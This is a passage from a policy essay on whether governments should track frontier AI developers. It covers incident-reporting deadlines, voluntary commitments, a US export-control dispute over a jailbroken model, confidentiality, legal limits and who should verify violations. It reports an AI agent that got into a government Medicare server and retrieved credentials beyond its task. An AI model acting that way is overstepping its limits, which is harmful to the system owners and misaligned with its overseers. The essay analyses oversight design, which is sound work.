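If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, as New York does, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by August 15, which was 26 days before it did. The flaw stayed open in the meantime, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, 26 days was more than enough time for someone who found the flaw to exploit it.

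A duty would also have settled where to send the notice. Kwon explained that OpenAI staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They wrote to a mailbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the message waited almost 36 hours. It took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A law naming an office that is staffed around the clock and must tell the others could also have saved most of those nine days.

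The early notice might well have contained mistakes, but waiting did not make OpenAI's account much more accurate. OpenAI took 29 days to check the facts before sending its September 10 email, which said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it corrected this in its public account, which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A sensible rule would require a short notice quickly and corrections as the company learns more, without punishing honest early errors.

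But no reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, which were more than half of the total delay. A deadline also wouldn't have stopped the agent or repaired an outdated server. OpenAI says that it now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm when they misuse the internet. It told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. Most of that improvement probably came from the monitoring, since a company can't report a hack until it detects it.

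A reporting deadline could even make detection worse. If it runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't search its logs never has to report anything. OpenAI searched its logs and ended up apologising to a foreign parliament. To avoid rewarding companies that don't search, a law would have to require developers to keep and check records of what their agents do on the internet, or set the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

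The definition also matters. A law that copied California's would probably not have required a notice, because nobody was hurt. With a very broad definition, a regulator would receive so many notices of minor events that it would soon have trouble finding the serious ones. OpenAI's list of Australian cases, for example, includes agents that downloaded health statistics which appear to have been public anyway.

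### Promises to the White House

The Medicare case is one incident at one company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence of what companies more generally disclose without legal pressure. Sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and sharing information about risks. The study divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the text. Two researchers independently looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what each item described. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

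The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as it reports, no company got full marks.) Some of the eleven mostly use other companies' models, so the promise was a poor fit for them.

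A score of zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, so the scores do not show the share of promises kept. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had not promised to publish such proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep some security details private. The promises were also often too vague to test. It is hard to see, for example, what would break a promise to "advance AI safety research". The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their promises than that companies broke them. That is nearly as useful for the third premise, because a government that relies on public information has the same problem.

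The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the leading US developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. A tracking law would mostly cover companies that already disclose the most.

### When a company changes its promise

A company can also drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

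Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If one developer stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the pause may make everyone less safe. Anthropic also made the change openly and added regular risk reports to the new version. It later disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so it evidently still holds back in some cases.

It does show that a company may abandon a voluntary promise under competitive pressure. Anthropic is one of the companies most committed to voluntary safeguards, yet it gave up its best-known one under such pressure, and it could withdraw its risk reports in the same way. A government that planned around either would have no legal remedy and might get no more notice than the public did.

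### What companies disclose anyway

It is hard to argue that the companies are hiding everything, because they disclose a good deal that they could have kept quiet. They publish long safety reports with their main models, and some of what they publish is unflattering. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 might help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and Google issued a similar warning about one of its Gemini models. OpenAI also looked for the Medicare breach, found it and reported it when apparently nobody else knew. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents.

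The claim that the disclosures are unreliable is easier to support. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* points out that OpenAI's disclosure came four weeks after the company learned of the incident, in a message that opened by describing "a security vulnerability" and closed with "Best". OpenAI notified New South Wales much faster, but only after the Prime Minister had publicly called the first delay unacceptable. Kwon told the inquiry that his staff had been trying to invent a standard for their own voluntary notices, and that a legal duty would set "clear expectations". His testimony describes the problem in the third premise well, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

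The companies that volunteer the most also take a commercial risk. OpenAI's search produced months of bad headlines, and a rival that never searched would have had none. A duty that applied to every frontier developer would remove some of that disadvantage.

The third premise therefore depends on the words "reliably" and "enough". It is true in the sense that companies choose what they disclose, how soon and to whom, but it would be false if it meant that they disclose nothing. Both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

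### Whether governments would decide better

The last premise is about what governments do with the facts. *Trust but Verify* says they face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's approach is to collect evidence from companies while it waits, so that legislators can write stricter rules later if the evidence supports them.

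A made-up example shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model will cause a $30 billion disaster. A strict rule would prevent it but cost the economy $10 billion. Doing nothing would cost $6 billion on average, so they decide to wait.

Now suppose developers' reports would warn of a real danger 80% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. Officials impose the rule only after a warning, so they impose it in 24% of cases, at an average cost of $2.4 billion across all cases. They miss a disaster in 4% of cases, which adds an average of $1.2 billion. The total falls from $6 billion to $3.6 billion, so the reports are worth $2.4 billion before subtracting the cost of collecting them.

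The benefit disappears if the warning comes after the disaster, or if officials would do the same thing whatever the reports contained. For example, an official who thought the chance of disaster was only 2% would not have enough reason to impose a $10 billion rule either way. A warning would raise that estimate to about 14%, which implies an average loss of only $4.2 billion. The warning might still justify something cheaper, such as sending government experts to examine the model.

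Australia shows how a government can react when it lacks regular evidence. In December 2025 its government decided that existing laws were enough. Eleven months later, after a single Medicare break-in that Marles had called "relatively minor", it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting, a new regulator and work on a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Some of this is probably overdue. But a government that had received regular reports since 2025 would have known whether the break-in was isolated or one of many, and could have responded accordingly. Fist and colleagues worry about the same pattern on a larger scale, with a political backlash leading to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

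Collecting reports doesn't help much if nobody in government can understand them. Kolt and colleagues list four things a recipient needs: enough security to protect the information, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence. They call the combination a new "muscle" that governments will need time and talent to develop. Australia's AI Safety Institute began with A$30 million and no statutory powers. That sum would pay for about six weeks of OpenAI's search through its own logs. An institute only has to judge the results of such a search, not repeat it, but it needs people who can tell when a company has searched in the wrong place.

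A lack of staff is a reason to start with a few important reports and to hire before adding more. It is a weak reason to collect nothing, because an agency with no reports has little work for experts and few ways to attract them.

Reports that nobody acts on are a more serious problem. The Medicare email is a small example. It contained what Services Australia needed to fix the server, but it sat unread for a day and a half. Once the right people had it, they investigated and began to secure the system, and the minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The facts led to better decisions, but only after they reached someone with the authority to make them. A confidential report about an unreleased model might never lead to a decision, because it would not make headlines and the official who reads it may lack the power to act or not want to upset an important company.

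The law can reduce this risk by placing duties on the government too. It could require the receiving office to acknowledge each report within a day, pass it to the affected agencies, and tell the legislature every year how many reports it received and how it responded. The fourth premise also assumes that officials will use the information for its intended purpose. Critics of tracking dispute this assumption.

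### How strong a duty the premises support

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. Few people deny that developers hold the facts, and a duty to report incidents requires only a modest version of the first premise. If an agent can accidentally break into a government server while looking up spending on skin medicines, a model can harm outsiders before it is released, whatever one believes about future catastrophes.

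Together, the premises make a strong case for requiring developers to give notice within a few days of finding that one of their models has got into someone else's systems without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers should also have to update the notice, and to keep and search the records that would reveal such incidents. The cost is modest except for the searching, which companies with fewer agents could do for much less than OpenAI. Australia's plan to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties fits this requirement well.

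The case for regular confidential reports on unreleased models and internal use depends more on the first premise, because the reports are mainly meant to warn of dangers that have not yet caused harm. The evidence dilemma provides much of the support needed, since it is a reason to collect information when nobody knows how serious the risk is. But the reports are worth requiring only if a government has people who can read them and an office that can respond.

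The argument does not justify letting officials block a model or prosecuting executives for failing to prevent what an agent does. Those powers would be justified only if severe harm were fairly likely and the government could judge a particular model well. Australia is considering a criminal offence while it is still building a regulator. It would do better to read the first year or two of mandatory reports before deciding on the offence.

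## The arguments against government tracking, and the replies

Someone can accept that developers hold dangerous secrets and still oppose sharing them with the government. Officials may use what they learn against companies they dislike, or lose it to foreign spies. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a recent example of how it behaves towards a developer it has fallen out with.

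### Punishing and favouring companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models but also wants "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A government that knows what each company is building could interfere just before a disfavoured company's most important launch, or tell a friendly company what its rival is planning.

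Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and a related model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order on June 30.

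Officials blamed Anthropic for the export controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that gave Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the order as a last resort after the company refused.

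Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

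The procedure was poor, whoever was right about the jailbreak. Gizmodo reported that Commerce's letter did not mention cybersecurity. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreigners from any country. A senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. All this is consistent with a campaign against Anthropic, but also with a hurried response by officials who believed the company had ignored a real danger.

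The government did not need tracking to issue the order, because Fable 5 was already public, Amazon supplied the finding, and export-control law gave the government the power to act. The order itself gave the government more information. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that the department could reimpose them if the company broke its commitments. A government with enough power over a company can get information from it without a tracking law.

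But a tracking law would give such a government more possible targets. Commerce's letter named two models that Anthropic had released. With a register of unreleased models, officials could have named one still in training, and the public might never have noticed. On the other hand, comparable test results for every company's models would have let a court or a congressional committee check Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. If it could, officials would have had to explain why they restricted only Anthropic.

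The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in February over the company's refusal to allow certain uses of its models. Amodei was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different statutes, which let it stop contractors from using the company's products in government work. The government said it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing national-security work the department considered authorised. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for speaking out.

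The courts have disagreed so far. On August 27 a federal judge in California blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation but left the department free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the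 executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's power in this case came from procurement law, and the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions because it was a customer. But the appeals court's reasoning should worry any company that has to describe its models to the government, because a candid report about what a model refuses to do could become evidence in a similar case. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. It also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm expects the ruling to encourage more aggressive moves against contractors the government dislikes. The technology industry association CCIA makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision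 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

A tracking law could forbid officials to use companies' reports in decisions about contracts or export controls. It could also require the agency to ask every company the same questions and to log who reads the answers. These rules would help most against officials who expect a court to enforce them, but courts are slow, and a government willing to lose in court can do a lot of damage before it does. The California ruling came more than five months after the designation, and the June order ended a week after a customer of the models sued over it.

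### The secret review framework

Favouritism is harder to spot when nobody outside the government knows the rules. Commerce did not publish its June letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The White House also plans to keep secret its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models, but argues that this framework leaves too much to officials' discretion. While officials were writing the framework, reviews went ahead without published criteria or firm deadlines. About 100 organisations got early access to models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen those organisations. The administration also reportedly told its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing assessments.

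Officials have good reason to keep some of the process secret. If they published their test questions, a developer could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the officials had missed. De Mooy would keep the test methods classified but publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Governments have applied export rules this way for decades, publishing the limits on encryption strength and computer performance but keeping the methods of assessment secret.

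She would also set a maximum length for the review. The June executive order allows up to 30 days but doesn't define when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy would let the company release its model when the period ends unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The company would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

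De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their model will face review. A compute threshold allows this but a capability threshold does not, so the government could use compute to warn a company that a review was likely, and test results to decide how thorough the review should be. The review deadline would also have to run from the day the reviewers received everything they needed, or a company could delay giving them access until the deadline passed.

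A company still could not fully check whether a classified test was fair. This is more of a problem for testing than for tracking, because a tracking agency can publish its questions and keep only the answers confidential.

### A central file for spies to steal

If one government office held reports from several developers, those reports would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. They could contain the locations of large clusters, the results of dangerous-capability tests and the weak points in each company's security.

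Hackers have broken into government systems that held similar files. In January 2024 they broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the data had been copied, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would receive the reports under several of the federal bills.

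Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance per year of having their most sensitive documents stolen. If they all send copies to an office with the same 2% risk, the expected number of thefts, counting each company's documents separately, roughly doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. The chance that all five companies' documents are stolen in one year rises far more, from about 1 in 300 million to about 1 in 50, if the risks are independent.

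The simplest remedy is to collect less information. To check whether a company has crossed a compute threshold, an agency needs the compute total and the evidence for it, but not the model's weights or code. If a test shows that a model can give working instructions for making a pathogen, the company can report the result without including the instructions. The agency can also delete details once it no longer needs them.

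The agency can keep the rest in separate systems, for example one for the companies' compute totals and another for their security weaknesses, with different staff and passwords. This makes it harder to combine records, which an agency sometimes has to do, for example to discover that a company has split a large training run between two cloud providers. In that case, it could ask each provider for the company's total instead of copying all of their records into one database.

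The most sensitive documents can stay with the developer. Inspectors would read them at its offices, on computers without an internet connection, and take away only their conclusions. To check later that the company had not altered a document, the agency could keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, and someone who stole the code could not recover a long document from it. But a matching hash only shows that the file has not changed, not that it was complete or true. The company would also learn which documents interested the inspectors.

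Incident reports are harder to leave with the company because officials may need them within hours, and a report about a software flaw is dangerous to hold until somebody fixes the flaw. Apart from incident reports, the agency can keep most of the material a spy would want off its own computers, so the risk of theft is a stronger argument against a large database than against tracking.

### Cost and competition

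Fist and colleagues want to avoid any regulatory system that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Reporting duties can do this unintentionally, because much of the cost is the same for every company. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to keep the records, write the reports and employ the lawyers. That would be 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue pace.

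Revenue thresholds remove most of this burden. A company that has just passed California's $500 million threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on such a programme, which is noticeable but unlikely to put it out of business. To cover laboratories that spend heavily before they earn much, a law could require a short notice from everyone who trains a frontier model and reserve the expensive duties for companies with high revenue or high spending.

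When the Commerce Department proposed its 2024 reporting rule, it expected at most 15 companies to qualify. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can afford to fill in a questionnaire. The costs would become a serious problem only if the law required something like OpenAI's search of its old logs, which cost more than $500,000 a day, or if the threshold stayed fixed and covered more companies as training got cheaper.

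Large companies can still gain in less obvious ways. They have the staff to help write the rules, and they can describe their own practices as the standard for everyone else. But they also do well without written rules. During the June dispute, Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington and met online with officials every day, according to Fox Business. A start-up would struggle to do the same. De Mooy makes this point about early access to models, which smaller firms and outside researchers lack the standing to negotiate. A small company is better off with a public form and a fixed deadline than with a system of private calls to the White House.

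The public also pays for the experts the agency needs to read the reports. Congress could recover that money with a fee based on each company's computing power. It should set the fee by law and pay the agency from the general budget, so that the agency does not depend on keeping a few large companies happy.

### From reports to licences

Another objection is that once officials have a list of models and a staff to study them, they will start requiring permission. The June executive order ruled out using its voluntary framework for mandatory licensing, but ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law. Fox Business' sources say the government had told the company that its release would be the first test case for the order.

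This is weaker evidence for a slippery slope than it looks, because the US had no federal tracking law at the time. Officials went straight from a voluntary framework to a licence requirement because export-control law already let them act quickly, or at least let them claim that it did. Tech Policy Press considers this use of export controls, and the precedent it sets, to be what was really new about the episode. Fewer reports would not have prevented it, but a statute that specified when the government could stop a model and required a judge's approval might have.

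A more persuasive version of the objection is that some supporters want tracking to lead to stricter rules. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, defends California's law partly on the grounds that the reports will help legislators write such rules later. Someone who thinks licensing would be a disaster can reasonably count that against the law. The reports could also show that stricter rules are unnecessary, but an agency with a budget and a reputation to protect may be slow to reach that conclusion. Congress could make the reporting duties expire after five years unless it renewed them, which would force a review of what the reports had achieved.

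Tracking could also spread from developers to their customers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods that inspectors can follow by serial number, which software lacks. Enforcing an order like the June one without a worldwide shutdown would require companies to check every user's nationality. A law on developers should say that it creates no such duty.

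### Tracking and the military race

Governments may also come to see AI models mainly as weapons. On the day Commerce lifted its order, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and took it as another reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A government that learns exactly how powerful its companies' models are may decide to use them for military purposes before a rival does the same with its own.

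A government that doesn't know what its companies have may assume that it is falling behind and push them to go faster. But better information about domestic companies doesn't reassure a foreign rival unless the governments share some of it. The rival could even become more anxious if it learns that American intelligence agencies now receive regular briefings on unreleased models.

The choice of agency therefore matters a lot. The June executive order put a group led by the National Security Agency in charge of the framework. A civilian office could instead receive the routine reports and pass on only those that concern weapons or foreign attacks. This would lower the temptation to treat every new model as a military asset, though a government in a crisis would probably get access to the other reports too.

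### What the law allows

A US president cannot create a general reporting duty by executive order because, as De Mooy notes, an order can only enforce powers that Congress has already granted. The June dispute shows how far officials may stretch such powers. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Commerce therefore needed to show that letting someone use a model amounts to releasing its technology.

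Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. A Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers, but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department might reply that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the form that computers run, and the rule on foreigners in the US explicitly excludes software in that form.

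Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal framework. In his view, some of a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter covered whole models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law covered it. A tracking statute would avoid the dispute, because Congress could state what companies have to report.

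Such a statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court considered these reports compelled opinion on controversial subjects.

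A report of how many chips a company used, or of a break-in by one of its agents, looks much more like the facts in *Zauderer* than an assessment of "catastrophic risk" does. Such an assessment is closer to an opinion, so a law that requires companies to publish one is easier to challenge. A law that requires only confidential reporting is safer from a free-speech challenge. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to telling the financial regulator what it owned. The court rejected the free-speech claim against reporting to the agency and left the question of publication for later.

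Trade secrets are property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency's disclosure of a pesticide company's test data could be a taking of property if the company had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if the law had warned beforehand that the agency might disclose the data. A tracking law should therefore specify, before anyone files, what will remain secret. Even a clear warning may not be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them.

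Inspections also face legal limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which concerned a rule letting police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they are penalized for refusing. An AI inspection law could meet this requirement by offering companies a quick hearing, except in emergencies.

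Under these cases, confidential, factual reporting is fairly safe, but compulsory publication of risk judgements is much less so. None of the cases involved a frontier AI company.

### Mistaking a complete register for safety

Even a legal, secure and fair system could make people feel safer than they are. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and warns that a threshold without other checks does more to reassure the regulator than to protect the public. A minister who hears that every covered company has filed its reports may not ask which companies the law leaves out, or whether anyone has checked the reports.

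Companies can also use the government's involvement to reassure customers. De Mooy notes that the government could encourage firms to join its voluntary framework by letting them say that their models had completed the 30-day review. In its June statement, Anthropic cited weeks of testing with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others as evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. Amazon's experts found their jailbreak within days of the release. Anthropic had acknowledged that no safeguard was perfect, and the jailbreak may have been minor, but the earlier tests had not found everything.

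False confidence can cancel out the benefit of a review. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a review catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, roughly a quarter of the original risk. If the company responds by dropping a safeguard that made harm from a dangerous model five times less likely, the public is slightly worse off than with no review.

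An agency can reduce this risk by publishing what it doesn't know. Its annual report could list the filings it hasn't verified, the kinds of model the law doesn't cover, and any incidents it first heard about from the press. The agency could also forbid companies to describe a filing as approval. But readers tend to remember the headline, and politicians have an interest in announcing that they have dealt with the problem.

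### Which objections better design can answer

Published thresholds, revenue tests and limits on the data collected would deal with most of the complaints about secrecy, cost and theft. The constitutional problems mainly concern what a government can make companies publish, so a law that keeps most reports confidential avoids many of them. These objections are good reasons to reject a badly written bill, but they don't show that the government should know less about frontier AI development.

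Three risks count against tracking itself. A future government might misuse the information, because no statute can guarantee that it will respect the limits. The reports might also make stricter control easier, which counts against tracking for people who oppose such control, and tracking might give false reassurance. All three risks grow as the government collects more. An incident report describes something that has already happened, often to someone outside the company, so withholding it protects the company and harms the victim. A detailed file on an unreleased model would be much more useful to a hostile official than an incident report, and its benefits to the public are less certain.

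Someone who distrusts the government may prefer no tracking law at all. But officials issued the June order and the Pentagon's designation without one, using broad powers they already had. Keeping the government uninformed would not remove those powers. Congress would have to narrow them separately, which is probably the more urgent reform for anyone worried about misuse.

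## Who should verify a suspected violation

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff won't use a new model until its safety tests are complete, and an employee tells a state official that engineers started using one two weeks early. The official has an accusation but no proof. The company would like the accusation to be false, and a government that has fallen out with the company might like it to be true, so neither is an ideal judge.

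### Four tasks that different bodies can do

Once the employee has noticed a possible violation, someone has to establish the facts, in this case from access logs and the dates on the test results. Suppose these show that twelve engineers tried the model for an afternoon before the tests ended. Whether this broke a rule is a separate and mostly legal question, because the framework might restrict all internal use or only extensive use. If it did, someone has to decide on a consequence, such as a fine or an order to stop.

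An office that takes tips can accept more error than one that imposes fines. It should expect most tips to be wrong, and it has still been useful if 4 of the 40 it gets in a year are right. But fining companies based on a tip alone would punish an innocent company nine times out of ten.

The tasks also call for different powers. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot fine airlines, while the Federal Aviation Administration can. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. People tend to tell investigators more when the investigators can't punish them. AI developers would probably also be more candid with an investigator that couldn't fine them, but not completely candid, because they would know that the regulator was going to read the findings.

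Splitting the tasks can also protect the company. In the June dispute over Fable 5, the administration both judged the jailbreak finding and imposed the restriction. A separate body could have established whether the jailbreak worked and whether other public models could do the same things. Officials would then have found it harder to act on weak evidence, though Anthropic would also have had less room to dispute a well-supported finding.

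But each handover takes time. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office, even though nobody disputed the facts. In an emergency, one official needs the power to order a short halt on incomplete evidence, as long as someone else checks that evidence soon afterwards.

### Who could establish the facts

Establishing the facts is the hardest task to assign, because the people who know most about a developer's systems usually work for the developer.

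| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence | Security clearance | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Best on its own systems | None | Some staff | Its board, and courts if it lies to an authority |
| An auditor the developer picks and pays | Whatever the contract or law provides | Good but scarce | Weak, because it wants the next contract | Few staff | Its client, and any body that licenses it |
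| An auditor someone else assigns | Needs a law or a binding agreement | Good but scarce | Stronger | Few staff | The body that assigns it |
| A government institute | Broad with a statute, otherwise by agreement | Depends on hiring | Independent of the company but not of politicians | Yes | The legislature and courts |
| An industry body | Through membership rules | Strong, often from members | Depends on who controls its board and budget | Few staff | Members, and any agency that supervises it |
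| Employees and watchdogs | Employees see part, watchdogs mostly see what is public | Varies | Employees risk their jobs, and some have grievances | Rarely | Mostly nobody |

The developer has to do some of the verification, whatever the law requires. Nobody else could have begun OpenAI's search of 50 petabytes of logs as quickly. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that internal audits are not independent and depend on the goodwill of the organisation conducting them. The practical answer is for the company to search and for an outsider to check samples of what it searched, including parts where it reported finding nothing.

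Employees are much better at noticing violations than at proving them. An engineer may know that colleagues used a model early without knowing that a manager had approved an exception. The engineer can still tell an investigator which log to read, which saves a lot of time when there are billions of records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates protected channels for whistleblowers as highly ready, meaning that they face no technological obstacle. It gives audit teams inside companies a medium rating and AI systems that monitor developers a low one. These ratings don't cover the social problem that an employee who reports an employer may never work in the industry again.

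Illinois's new law and the FRONTIER Act both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials must review only the reports from developers and may ignore the rest. Reports from outsiders are the most likely to reveal something a developer has concealed, so a law should at least require someone to read them.

The case for a government investigator is strongest when the evidence is classified, since Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the clearances. If a company is accused of hiding a test in which its model helped design a nuclear weapon, an auditor without a clearance may not be allowed to learn whether the model's answers were correct. A government institute also doesn't risk losing a client by reporting a violation.

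But legal powers don't make up for a lack of expertise. Before Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008, the SEC had received six substantive complaints about him and opened several examinations and investigations. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency's staff had never checked with an independent party whether his trades took place. An AI agency could fail in the same way if its staff accepted a developer's summary of its logs because they didn't know how to query the logs themselves.

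Political pressure is the other difficulty. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told its own testing centre to stop publishing assessments, which shows how easily a government can silence its experts. A president who is fighting a company could also press those experts for a damaging finding about it, or a favourable one about a rival. An institute with its own budget and a director whom the president can't easily remove would be safer, though the courts have recently allowed presidents to dismiss more such officials.

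For most accusations, then, a private investigator looks better than a government one, as long as the accused company can't choose the investigator. There is good experimental evidence that this condition matters.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm. The factory hired and paid the firm. The state could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would often have cost around $800 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

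Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
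- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

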